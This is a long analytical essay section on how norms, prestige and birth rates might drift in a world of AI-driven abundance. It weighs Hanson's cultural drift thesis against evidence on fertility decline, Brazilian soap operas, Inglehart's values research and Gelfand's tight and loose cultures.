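### What prestige would track under abundance

If machines do the farming, a full barn no longer shows who farms well. People would still look for someone to copy, and they might turn to whoever has the most followers, the best looks, the rarest possessions or the greatest willingness to suffer for a cause. (Some might admire AI systems more than any person.)

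Status contests would probably grow under abundance. Machines can give everyone a house but not high status, because status depends on rank. People with no need to earn a living would also have more time to compete. Most importantly, abundance would remove much of the penalty that limits a contest. In the yam example, a contest with a k of 1.2 stopped at 16.7 kg because exhausted growers lost learners. If a grower's household eats well however he spends his days, that penalty may disappear, and the same contest would keep escalating.

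Abundance might also make contests for prestige more dangerous. Once a machine can grow a yam of any size, a giant yam will no longer impress people. Machines can't supply a person's own time, pain or risk, so people might compete by fasting longer, climbing without ropes or following ever stricter rules of purity. Such contests would harm people's bodies, and more wealth would not make the harm much easier to bear.

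On the other hand, people in experiments stopped relying on prestige when it predicted nothing, and they might do the same outside the laboratory. They could often still see for themselves who was good at music, cooking or friendship. Chess players still admire human champions, and can check their games move by move, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Pain and boredom would also limit contests for prestige even if poverty didn't, because miserable people have a reason to stop.

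Prestige can also reward conduct that helps others. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) draws on anthropological evidence that prestigious leaders may help their communities cooperate, and models how this could evolve. Generosity is associated with prestige in both experiments and fieldwork. Giving away goods would mean little if everyone had plenty, but giving up an afternoon to sit with a sick neighbour would still be a sacrifice. Even if people competed to do this to excess, they might be better off than if they competed over yams.

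More status contests therefore seem likely, but most would probably be harmless or short-lived. The dangerous ones would be those whose harm comes late or falls on someone else. When people climb without ropes, their friends soon learn how dangerous it is. But if parents competed over how completely they shielded their children from difficulty, the children might be thirty before anyone could judge the result, and by then they would have learned to admire such shielding themselves.

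## Is modern culture already drifting? Hanson's argument and low birth rates

The economist Robin Hanson, who calls unselected change "cultural drift", thinks rich societies have already lost most of the pressure that once kept harmful norms in check. His main evidence is falling birth rates. People in nearly every country are having fewer children than their grandparents did, though most are richer, healthier and safer. If he is right, some of the changes abundance would bring to norms have been under way for a century or more.

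### Four conditions

Hanson separates habits that one person can change alone from rules that people can only change together. An employee can take notes however she likes, but a company has to document its work in a consistent way, so a better system spreads mainly when the firms using it outlast their rivals. Rules about marriage, or about what counts as a successful life, are also shared. Hanson thinks such rules improve mostly through selection between groups, and he believes they are the ones going wrong. He expects technology to keep improving while norms get worse, because a firm can try a new machine by itself and soon see whether it pays.

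In *Our Big Oops*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares a culture to a car. A driver stays on the road if she sees and steers well enough for her speed and the sharpness of the bends. Similarly, norms stay useful if groups vary enough and selection between them is strong enough, given how fast outside circumstances change and how fast norms change for reasons other than selection. Hanson thinks all four factors have worsened since about 1700. The table follows the account he gave Ivan in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

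| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, and an elite that thinks alike everywhere |
| Selection | War, famine and disease finish off cultures that go wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to matter |
| Outside change | The world economy doubles about every 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
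| Internal change | People try to live as their parents did | Activists and youth movements set out to change norms |

Some of the resulting change would be random. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that modern people inherit broad ideals more than specific customs, and that ideals are harder to copy. Two sisters who watch adults to learn what "fairness" means may form slightly different ideas of it. Such errors would cancel out if everyone learned from different people, but they learn much of this from the same films, songs and famous events.

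Hanson expects other changes to have a direction. He thinks farming societies trained people out of some forager habits, and that people are returning to them now that famine and war no longer threaten those who do. He lists travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity as increasing, and war, self-control, work, religion and fertility as declining. The models of copying predict this pattern when a shared preference outlasts the material pressure against it.

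Hanson forecasts that world population and the economy will peak and then shrink, that innovation will nearly stop, and that small devout groups with large families will eventually replace today's dominant culture.

### Is there one world culture, and did selection ever keep up?

Ivan objected that religious and conservative people still have more children than others, so some variety remains. Hanson replied that two cultures, or even ten, are very few compared with hundreds of thousands. He doesn't count differences in food, dress or holidays, because they hardly affect who survives.

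But his figure for 1700 probably exaggerates the variety. Neighbouring villages often shared a religion, a way of inheriting land and a usual age of marriage, and a famine that emptied one village could not select against customs its neighbours also had. Hanson has since called counting cultures sloppy. In *Cultural Network Structure*, he prefers to measure how many more ties people have within their own cluster than with outsiders. By that measure variety has very likely fallen, since teenagers in Lagos and Lima can now watch the same videos, but he does not estimate how far.

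His claim about selection is more doubtful. He says that when a peasant culture went wrong, its neighbours quickly replaced it. But records from New Guinea imply that group extinction would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a useful norm, which would barely keep pace with an economy that doubled every thousand years. Many villages also died for reasons unrelated to their norms, such as lying on an army's route. If selection between groups was weak even in 1700, something else must have kept most norms workable. It may have been people's own judgment or their habit of copying successful neighbours, both of which people still have.

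Hanson's own account of history also suggests that selection continued long after 1700. He told Ivan that liberal norms probably spread over the last few centuries because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared being left behind. That is cultural group selection through imitation, and it happened while he says selection was fading.

Hanson also cites biology. He says more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats with many small species, such as coral reefs and rivers, than from ancestors in large open habitats. He infers that selection between species mattered more than selection within them, and that the same holds for cultures. A reader of *Cultural Network Structure* argues that the number of species is a poor measure, since there are a huge number of beetle species and only three elephant species. The same discussion includes a challenge to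 Hanson's statement that most scholars of cultural evolution regard group selection as a key force. A rival school explains much of culture by how people respond to their surroundings.

### Are new norms a response to new conditions?

Hanson's favourite example of internal change is Modernism, the movement of artists and writers who broke with Victorian ideals around 1900. He thinks they sought novelty for prestige and had no good evidence that the old ideals were failing. Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed, saying the Modernists were reacting to factory life, brutal colonial rule and war on a scale nobody had seen before. More generally, norms need to change quickly when the world does, and the customs of 1700 might serve people worse today than the ones that replaced them.

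Hanson accepts that norms now have to change quickly, but he complains that reformers, especially young people, choose their causes for reasons unrelated to what would help their society last. In his informal surveys, the young won at least three quarters of their conflicts with the old. But winning doesn't show that the young were wrong about what needed to change, and he has no independent measure of whether they were.

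Hanson believes that unselected changes do harm on average but admits it is much harder to say which ones do. This makes the general theory difficult to test. One critic compared this reasoning to the way some biologists attribute any puzzling trait to genetic drift before looking for its use. The claim about foragers is easier to check, because it would be wrong if rich and secure people became steadily more devout, warlike and hard-working.

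### Adaptive for whom?

A culture that dies out because its members have too few children is maladaptive, but its replacement by a more fertile one is selection working normally. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* therefore asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish, a Christian farming people in North America, one day outnumbered secular liberals, cultural evolution would still be working, and the change would be a loss only to people who valued what the Amish reject.

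Hanson replied under the post that this is what he means. Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its fall, and people who prize open inquiry have reason to worry about successors who don't. In *Our Big Oops* he adds that a lineage must survive to achieve anything else. On this reading, adaptive norms are a means of protecting other values.

That is a reasonable position, but the method can undermine the goal. Competition between cultures might favor people who care more about their own group than about outsiders, so someone who thinks everybody's welfare counts equally might prefer less competition. Hanson says that more poverty, war and disease might restore selection, though they would obviously do severe harm. Another of his readers asked whether people would be better off today if culture had stopped changing in 1500, when most people would have been appalled to see women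 vote.

People also disagree about whether selection has weakened at all. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that ideas that lower fertility are under strong selection to spread. They can spread through other people's children, as when scholars with small families pass on their devotion to many pupils. The reader compared such ideas to parasites that make their hosts less fertile while multiplying fast themselves.

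Both descriptions can be true, since ideas can compete for attention while nothing corrects their effect on births. But they suggest different remedies. If norms are drifting for lack of competition, more cultural variety would help. If ideas about small families spread like an infection, variety would do little unless groups also limited their contact with outsiders, as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) do.

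### How far births have fallen

Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman at which a population would eventually hold steady. It is about 2.1 in rich countries and closer to 2.2 for the whole world, because more children die young in poor countries. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world's fertility rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, and counted 63 countries and areas whose populations had already peaked.

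The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility was probably below replacement for the first time. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Chamie (2026), in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, gives the American rate as 1.6, the lowest on record. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.97 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025, according to a Russian news report, АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026).

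A fertility rate below replacement is not necessarily a disaster. *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) argues against treating exact replacement as the goal. But a rate of 0.87 children per woman, if it lasted, would make each generation less than half the size of the one before.

Random drift is a poor explanation for a fall this widespread, because births should then have risen in some countries while they fell in others. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and territories and found a downward trend in 219, with no sign of levelling off in any of them. A single world culture could drift at random and lower births everywhere, but the decline began long before any such culture existed. French births started to fall in the eighteenth century, when France was in many ways still poor, and smaller families then spread across Europe,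 reaching places culturally close to France first. On Hanson's account, the French state merged its peasant cultures into one nation only in the late nineteenth century. The decline therefore started while his four conditions still looked healthy, so a new idea about family size can apparently spread without peace, plenty or a world elite.

### Competing explanations

Hanson has considered nine possible causes and asked AI models how much each contributes. His readers were rightly sceptical of the numbers, which had no clear basis, but the list is useful.

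Status competition is the cause closest to Hanson's theory. People gain standing through long education, a career and life in a big city, which take up years when they might have had children. If people admire those who studied longest, the expected length of study can keep rising, much like the size of the yams on Pohnpei. But education can't be the whole explanation, because births have also fallen among women who never went to school. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 had fallen in every group.

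Many young people say they can't afford children. Housing, childcare and lost pay are real burdens, but people had far larger families when they were much poorer. Cost is a better explanation for low birth rates if it depends on what parents think a child needs. A couple who believe each child must have a bedroom and a university degree will find a third child expensive at almost any income. In that case, rising expectations explain much of the fall in birth rates.

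Contraception lets people have the number of children they want, but it doesn't explain why they want fewer. Brazil's government never adopted a policy of limiting births, and for a time it banned advertisements for contraceptives, yet fertility there dropped from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000.

Couples who move to the city, away from relatives, may have fewer children because they lose help with childcare and face less family pressure to have another baby. This explanation fits the early decline in birth rates well, but it fits less well in countries where most families moved to cities generations ago and births are still falling.

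The remaining possibility is that people's priorities have changed, so that they would choose fewer children even if they had plenty of money and a grandmother next door to help. On its own, this nearly restates the fact that people are choosing to have fewer children. It explains more if we can show that something changed their priorities before births fell. The best-known test of this uses the spread of television in Brazil.

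### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

For decades most Brazilians, rich and poor, watched the evening soap opera, or *novela*, on the Globo network. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examined 115 Globo novelas from 1965 to 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman could expect to have almost six.

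Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so the researchers could compare births in places with and without it. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) reports their finding that women in places with the signal were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in any one year, a drop equal to 5 percent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had about the same effect. The signal's arrival accounted for about 7 percent of the overall fall in fertility.

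In a draft of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues (2008) checked whether Globo had gone first to places where families were already shrinking. They found that births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and that a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. Governments had also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had little to do with family size.

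Other findings suggest that the stories had an effect beyond that of television itself. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular names for new babies had a 33 percent chance of including a main character's name from that year's programmes, compared with 8.5 percent elsewhere. The effect on births was larger among women close in age to the heroine, and after plots in which characters improved their social position. A rival network that showed imported Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect, although Globo might already have influenced its viewers.

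The seven percent estimate leaves most of the decline to other causes. It could be too low, because the comparison would miss any influence that spread by word of mouth to towns without the signal. The study is still good evidence that admired people, even fictional ones, can change how many children others have. The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, whose lives least resembled those on the screen.

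The history of the programmes partly supports both sides of the argument about drift. Several of the writers were in trouble with Brazil's military rulers and used their plots to promote new values, such as women's independence, much as Hanson's cultural activists would. But Globo kept the programmes on the air because 60 to 80 million people watched them. The ideas had therefore survived strong competition for attention, although that competition did not depend on how many children the viewers went on to have.

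### Would selection bring births back up?

Groups that have many children, and whose children stay in the group, should make up a growing share of the population. Hanson told Ivan that the Amish have doubled every 20 years for over a century and now number about 400,000. If that continued, they would reach 8 billion in a little under 290 years.

Small changes in how many people leave greatly affect the group's growth. Suppose, for simplicity, that a generation lasts 20 years and the group would double each generation if everybody stayed.

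| Share of each generation that leaves | Growth per generation | Time for one million to become 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 260 years |
| 10% | 80% | 310 years |
| 25% | 50% | 440 years |
| 40% | 20% | 990 years |
| 50% | None | Never |

Smaller families reduce the group's growth, as departures do. If the group had only enough children to grow by half each generation, and 40 percent of the children left, it would instead shrink by a tenth.

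The growth rate of the Amish already accounts for people who leave, so the question is whether they can keep having large families and retaining members as their numbers grow. At 400,000 people, they can farm, avoid most technology and rely on outsiders for hospitals and defence, but at 4 billion they would have to provide these themselves and might change a great deal in doing so. Some might also become more liberal and break away, as one commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests. A group's descendants can also multiply without keeping its norms. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* mentions an estimate that a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, but few of these descendants live as Puritans.

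Hanson compares the Amish with the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries. But the early Christians also won converts, so they grew much faster than they could have through births alone, which is mainly how the Amish grow.

Selection could also work through genes, without any separate community. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) starts from the fact that most children come from larger-than-average families. If five women have one child each and five have three, the average woman has two children, but the average child belongs to a family of 2.5. Twin and family studies suggest that genes account for roughly 20 to 40 percent of the differences in how many children people have in modern societies. Children from large families should therefore tend to have slightly more children.

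Collins and Page set this share, the heritability, at 30 percent. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the average child's family has exactly one more child than the average woman does. Together these assumptions raise fertility by 0.3 children per woman in every 30-year generation, so a country with a rate of 1.6 would reach 2.5 in 90 years. Their median projection for the end of the century was a world fertility rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the UN's method.

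Arenberg and colleagues reply that such growth is possible but far from guaranteed. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and let p be the chance that a daughter keeps to the group's ways. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

p × F > 1.

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. Of the daughters born into the group, 80 percent stay, and 25 percent of those born outside join it. The total population declines even though daughters clearly take after their mothers and the high-fertility group is above replacement. But the decline is only about 1.3 percent per generation, and the population would grow if 85 percent of the group's daughters stayed.

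So the dispute is about whether any group will keep having large families and retain its children as members for long enough. Recent evidence mostly favours Arenberg and colleagues, who found fertility falling in 46 of 48 mainly developing countries. In the United States, women who attended religious services still had more children than those who did not, but family size fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

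World fertility has already fallen to about the level that Collins and Page projected for 2100. Their model also projects that North American fertility will rise to 2.67 by then, but the American rate has fallen to a record low. A few years of data can't refute a forecast for a century, and Collins and Page warned that new ways of living could delay the recovery. But new ways of living have kept appearing for two hundred years, so it is a large assumption that they will stop.

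Other work is divided. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used data from 40 developing countries and found that the link between parents' and children's family sizes broke down when births began to fall, then grew stronger later. Selection may therefore have a stronger effect in the future than it has had so far. Galiani and Sosa, in *Composition Beats Collapse*, model parents who deliberately pass on their traditions, and find that religious groups that have many children and lose few members become a larger share of the population until total population grows. Hanson is less confident of a quick recovery. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that no such rebound appeared during the centuries when ancient Greece and Rome declined.

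Selection will probably raise birth rates eventually, if only because people who resist whatever is lowering them will have more descendants. On any of these accounts, this would take generations, possibly many centuries.

### Birth rates when machines do the work

In at least one respect, the fall in births fits the idea that plenty weakens norms. Parents in poor farming societies needed children to work the land and to support them in old age. Pensions removed much of that need, and a couple without children can now live at least as comfortably as their neighbours. No hardship pushes them, or those who copy them, back towards larger families. But births are also falling where people are poor, so plenty is at most one cause among several. Raising a child also takes about twenty years of effort, so the norm of having several is much more vulnerable than a norm that takes little effort, such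 as courtesy.

Governments publish birth rates every year, and several now treat the decline as an emergency, but they have not reversed it. China introduced new measures to support families in 2024, and Singapore announced a large increase in its own support after its fertility rate fell to 0.87. If societies struggle to restore a norm whose decline they can measure precisely, they may have even more trouble restoring honesty or courage, which are far harder to measure.

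Whether low fertility counts as value drift depends on what earlier generations would have thought of it. A woman who had eight children in 1900 and buried three might envy a granddaughter who chose to have two. She might feel differently about a family or country in which people chose to have almost no children.

Current birth rates are a poor guide to a world with advanced AI, because AI could change most of their suspected causes. If machines did nearly all the work, nobody would need to spend their twenties qualifying for a career, and household robots could feed babies at night, so some people might have more children. But more absorbing entertainment or artificial companions might make people less interested in raising a family or finding a partner. Collins and Page name robotics, AI, virtual reality and new reproductive medicine among the developments that could raise or lower fertility.

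AI would also weaken Hanson's forecast of economic decline. He expects innovation to dry up as the population falls, and relies on economic models whose best-known author, Charles Jones, says they are not a forecast. Robert Boyd thinks research institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing researchers, but according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift* he doubts it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks remain. Many AI researchers expect it much sooner. If they are right, invention could stay rapid while the population shrinks, though AI would not by itself correct the population's norms.

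Selection through births would continue under abundance. Even if every way of life were equally comfortable, some people would have more children than others, and any of their norms those children kept would slowly become more common. The main exception would be a world where machines also raised children, since the number of children might then no longer depend on what parents valued.

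## Values that follow living conditions

Hanson blames weaker selection for the decline of religion, war and self-control in rich countries. A rival explanation is that people everywhere respond to safety and plenty in much the same way. If so, values will shift in a predictable direction as life gets easier, and may shift back if it gets harder. Hanson's claim that people are returning to forager habits is close to this view. Selection still wouldn't be driving the change, since norms would spread or fade regardless of how well the people who held them did. But the change wouldn't be random, and earlier generations might have welcomed some of it.

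### Growing up secure

In the 1970s the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people value most what was scarce when they were young. A woman who went hungry as a child puts order and a steady income first, even after she becomes comfortable. Her granddaughter has never worried about a meal, so she cares more about choosing her own work, partner and beliefs. Inglehart called the granddaughter's priorities postmaterialist. He later wrote of self-expression values, which include personal autonomy, tolerance of unusual ways of life and a say in politics. On his account, a country's values change mostly as secure generations replace insecure ones.

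The main evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned large samples of adults around the world since 1981. Among 76 countries, those with similar incomes have given similar answers for forty years. Individual countries often fit the thesis too. Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 two decades later, while income per person doubled to about $50,000.

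Much else changed in Canada over those years, including the law on same-sex marriage. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because rich countries also tend to have more schooling and different political histories. The thesis is also about security, which poor people in a rich country may lack.

### Tight and loose cultures

The psychologist Michele Gelfand emphasizes danger. She calls a culture tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if its norms are weaker and it tolerates more. She argues that people who face floods, famine or invasion have to coordinate to survive, so they punish anyone who deviates, while people who face few dangers can let others go their own way.

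*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) tested this by surveying 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. Most nations had about 200 respondents, roughly half of them students. Respondents judged six statements about how clear and strict their country's norms were. They also rated whether 12 kinds of behaviour, such as singing, swearing and flirting, were appropriate in 15 settings, from a funeral to a party. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, and the United States scored 5.1.

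Tighter nations had faced more of nearly every danger studied, even after the researchers adjusted for national income. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Danger or pressure | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones and droughts | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
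| Historical prevalence of disease | 0.36 |

Most of these correlations are moderate. One of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation between nations. Ukraine had the loosest score although it suffered famine and invasion in the twentieth century, while safe and prosperous Norway had a tight score of 9.5. The samples were not representative (the Ukrainians all came from Odessa), and Gelfand accepts that causation probably runs in both directions.

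Wealth on its own seems to matter less than danger. *Social Justice and Social Order* reports no linear relationship between nations' tightness and their income per person in 2003. The richest nations tended to be in the middle of the tightness scale. If danger is what tightens norms, AI could make people rich without loosening their norms if they still feared war, disease or AI itself.

### Have norms loosened over time?

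*The loosening of American culture over 200 years* (Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues, 2019) tracked one country over time by measuring how often 20 words linked to tightness and 20 linked to looseness appeared in Google's collection of books. The researchers started with a few obvious words, such as "obey" and "freedom", and used software to find others that appear alongside them in news articles. A colleague who didn't know the hypothesis then picked out the relevant ones. Between 1800 and 2000, the loose words steadily became more common relative to the tight ones.

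Word use might reflect literary fashion, so Jackson and his co-authors compared their index with five other signs of strict norms. As they expected, religious belief, laws passed by Congress and Supreme Court cases rose and fell with the index, while swearing on television moved in the opposite direction. Executions did not follow the expected pattern. The researchers also linked loosening to more creativity, such as more patents, and to less order, such as more household debt.

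These checks are much weaker than they look. Koplenig and Wolfer (2022), in *Both the validity of the cultural tightness index and the association*, point out that almost any two things that rise or fall steadily will correlate. They compared the index with tens of thousands of unrelated series. In every group of series that had trends, at least 88 percent of the correlations were statistically significant. The index even correlated with the number of landline telephones in 115 countries and regions. When they used a method that accounts for trends, the index was significantly related to only one of the five signs of strictness and to none of the eight measures of creativity and order.

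Koplenig and Wolfer take no position on whether American norms loosened. They probably have loosened somewhat since 1800, since Massachusetts jailed a man for blasphemy as late as 1838. But the word counts can't show how much norms loosened or why.

More direct evidence suggests that everyday norms have barely loosened in recent decades. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) used a survey from 2023 and 2024 to repeat many of Gelfand's questions about behaviour, and compared the answers in 22 societies. After adjustment for age and sex, the average rating on a six-point scale of appropriateness rose by only 0.03 points in twenty years.

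That average combines larger changes in both directions. Ratings rose by 0.56 points for crying and 0.48 for listening to music on headphones, but fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. People seem to have become more tolerant of behaviour that mainly concerns the person doing it, and stricter about behaviour that may bother someone else. Most of these shifts were similar across societies. "Looser" is too simple a description of the change, although the samples were again unrepresentative and two surveys can't show whether the change was steady.

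### Affluence and self-denial

Prosperity may once have pushed values towards restraint. Between roughly 500 and 300 BCE, traditions that prized self-discipline and often preached morality, including Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism, appeared in China, northern India and the eastern Mediterranean. Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015), in *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, tested what best explains the timing. They measured prosperity by energy capture, the energy people obtain from food, fuel and other sources. Prosperity had risen sharply in all three regions just before the traditions appeared, and in their models it explained the timing, while population size and political complexity did not. The threshold for these traditions to appear was about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day.

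They suggest that people who feel secure are freer to think long term. A farmer who may starve next winter has good reason to grab what he can now, while one with full stores gains more from self-control and a reputation for fairness. On this account, the new religions turned habits that prosperity had already made worthwhile into moral rules.

The evidence is open to serious doubt. Turchin objects that the change was not confined to three places and two centuries, and that the energy estimates for this period are shaky. In the Scientific American article *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the biologist Bernard Crespi suggested that religion may instead have made societies richer by helping people cooperate. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) compared several theories in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, using Seshat, a databank that records past societies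 at 100-year intervals. They concluded that warfare, supported by plentiful resources, played a major role in the rise of such religions. If so, competition between groups drove the change, and wealth mainly helped to support it.

Baumard and colleagues argue that affluence led people towards self-denial in the ancient world, while Inglehart argues that it led them towards self-expression in the modern one. Ancient Origins' *Wealth and Religion Tied through Time* quotes a possible reconciliation from Banerjee and Bloom, that moralising religion may need some wealth to get started and then fade as wealth grows. This is plausible, but it weakens any forecast about AI abundance, because if the relationship has already reversed once, it could do so again at levels of wealth that nobody has experienced.

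### Energy and the values that suit it

The historian Ian Morris, who produced the energy estimates, argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that each way of capturing energy favours values that help a society use it. Foragers move often and own little, so they tend to share and to resent anyone who gives orders, but they are fairly ready to settle quarrels by force. Farming societies depend on heavy labour, inherited land and rulers who keep the peace, and their people usually accept kings, landlords and the authority of husbands. Fossil-fuel economies do best with educated, mobile workers and large markets, which favour political and gender equality and a strong dislike of violence.

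Morris explains the fit between values and energy sources partly by competition, since societies whose values suited their source of energy tended to outdo the others. This makes his theory partly one of functional selection. It is less reassuring than Inglehart's because it might predict a return to hierarchy if machines replaced educated workers, even in a society where everyone was comfortable. Garfinkel similarly expects democracy to decline.

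The theory is hard to test because it covers only three broad stages and each has exceptions. Classical Athens, for example, depended on farming but let poor male citizens vote, though it kept slaves and excluded women. Three stages also give little basis for predicting a fourth.

### Safety and moral progress

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell base an argument about moral progress on the link between safety and values. They argue that early humans had good reason to be wary of strangers, who might bring disease, steal food or attack. But people who were always hostile would have missed valuable chances to trade and form alliances. Buchanan and Powell infer that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response that appears when there are signs of danger and stays inactive when people are safe.

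People can also reason about their own rules and notice inconsistencies. Where medicine, courts and trade have made strangers less dangerous, this reasoning can extend moral concern to foreigners, despised minorities and animals. Easing these pressures therefore allows moral progress, which is nearly the opposite of Millidge's claim that competition keeps people kind. For example, if machines could grow meat without animals, people might find it easier to admit that slaughterhouses were cruel, because they could still eat meat.

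Even when people are safe, someone still has to make the moral case and build institutions that protect the gains, and Buchanan and Powell don't claim otherwise. Abundance would also do little to stop a politician from reviving old hostilities by describing a minority as criminal or diseased, because people respond to the dangers they believe in.

The claim that hostility is conditional also needs better evidence than correlations between countries. But if Buchanan and Powell are right, some of the changes abundance brought would not be value drift. A slave owner who came to see, after honest reflection, that slavery was wrong would have endorsed the values that replaced his own.

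### Did values change before wealth did?

If wealth changes values, wealth should change first. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, tested which changed first, using data from 109 countries. Nobody ran values surveys in 1910, so they grouped people surveyed between 1990 and 2014 by decade of birth. For instance, they used the answers of people born in the 1910s as a record of values in that decade. They then tested whether secularism, meaning that religion was less important in people's lives, predicted later income or income predicted later secularism.

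Secularism rose before income did. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in secularism predicted an extra $1,000 of income per person after ten years and $5,000 after thirty, in 1990 dollars. Income did not predict later secularism. Tolerance of things such as divorce and abortion predicted growth even better, and once Ruck and colleagues included it, secularism no longer predicted growth. They conclude that economic growth did not cause secularisation in the past, though something else may have caused both.

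That conclusion is too strong for the method. If growing prosperity made people of every age less religious at once, the gaps between generations would stay the same, and a comparison of birth decades would miss the change. Secularism in one decade also predicted secularism in the next so closely that little variation was left for income to explain. Income is also only a rough measure of security, since vaccines, peace or a state pension might make children's lives safer well before a country becomes rich.

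Even so, the result counts against the view that values are a by-product of wealth. Ruck and colleagues propose that tolerance helped economies grow by bringing more people, especially women, into economic life. This suggests a different worry about abundance, which is that if machines did the work, intolerance would no longer hold an economy back in that way.

### Richer and further apart

The World Values Survey shows countries' values moving apart as the world grew richer. If security pushed values in the same direction everywhere, countries should have become more alike. Answers to 27 of 40 questions included in every round from 1981 to 2022 became more varied across countries, and the spread in views on homosexuality more than doubled. The share of people who thought it especially important for children to learn obedience fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49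 percent in Pakistan.

Some of this divergence comes from countries moving in the same direction at different speeds. Hong Kong and Canada had about the same income per person in both 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose by about half in both places, from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, and the gap between them also grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30. On other questions the two moved in opposite directions. The share who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada.

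Income is therefore only part of the explanation. Neighbouring countries, and countries with similar religions, have grown more alike. Their people may interpret prosperity through a shared history, or use their new wealth to assert traditions that set them apart from the West. The divergence slowed in later rounds, so it may not continue, but it is still a good reason to doubt that abundance would lead everyone to the values of Sweden or Canada.

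### Wealth without work

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closer to AI abundance than any welfare state does. The governments of Qatar and Kuwait earn most of their money from oil and gas, give many citizens public jobs and do not tax their wages. Foreigners do most of the manual work. For a Qatari family, these workers already do much of what machines might one day do for everyone, though unlike machines they can suffer when people treat them badly.

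If the simplest version of Inglehart's thesis is right, such families should be moving quickly towards self-expression values. Yet rising wealth hasn't brought a general decline of religion in the Middle East, and in some countries religion has grown stronger. One explanation is that too little time has passed. Many older Qataris grew up poor and raised their children by the norms they knew.

Another explanation is that modern values came more from modern work than from money. The political scientist Michael Ross argues that oil income holds back the export factories that drew women into paid work elsewhere, and so limits women's political influence. On this view, women gain independence by earning their own wages and meeting colleagues outside the family, and a state allowance can't replace that. Governments also matter, because a ruler who doesn't need taxes has less reason to bargain with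 his people, and can pay for religious schools and punish critics.

Norway shows that oil itself does not prevent liberal values. But it was already an industrial democracy when it found oil, and most of its adults still work. Neither case settles what AI would do. If security is enough to change values, abundance should strengthen autonomy and tolerance almost everywhere. If the change also requires paid work and bargaining power, countries that already have liberal institutions might keep liberal values for a time, while others might become rich without ever adopting them.

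### Three forecasts for a rich world with AI

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict about which way values would drift, how much societies would agree, and what would happen if the machines failed and hardship returned.

| | Direction | Agreement between societies | If hardship returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values follow living conditions | Towards autonomy and tolerance, as long as people feel safe | Equally secure societies grow more alike | Values move back, perhaps a generation late |
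| Random drift | None | Societies wander apart unless they copy each other | Old norms return only by chance or if selection favours them again |
| Runaway prestige | Towards more extreme versions of whatever people admire | Each group with its own idols goes its own way | Exhausting contests shrink, though the tastes behind them may last |

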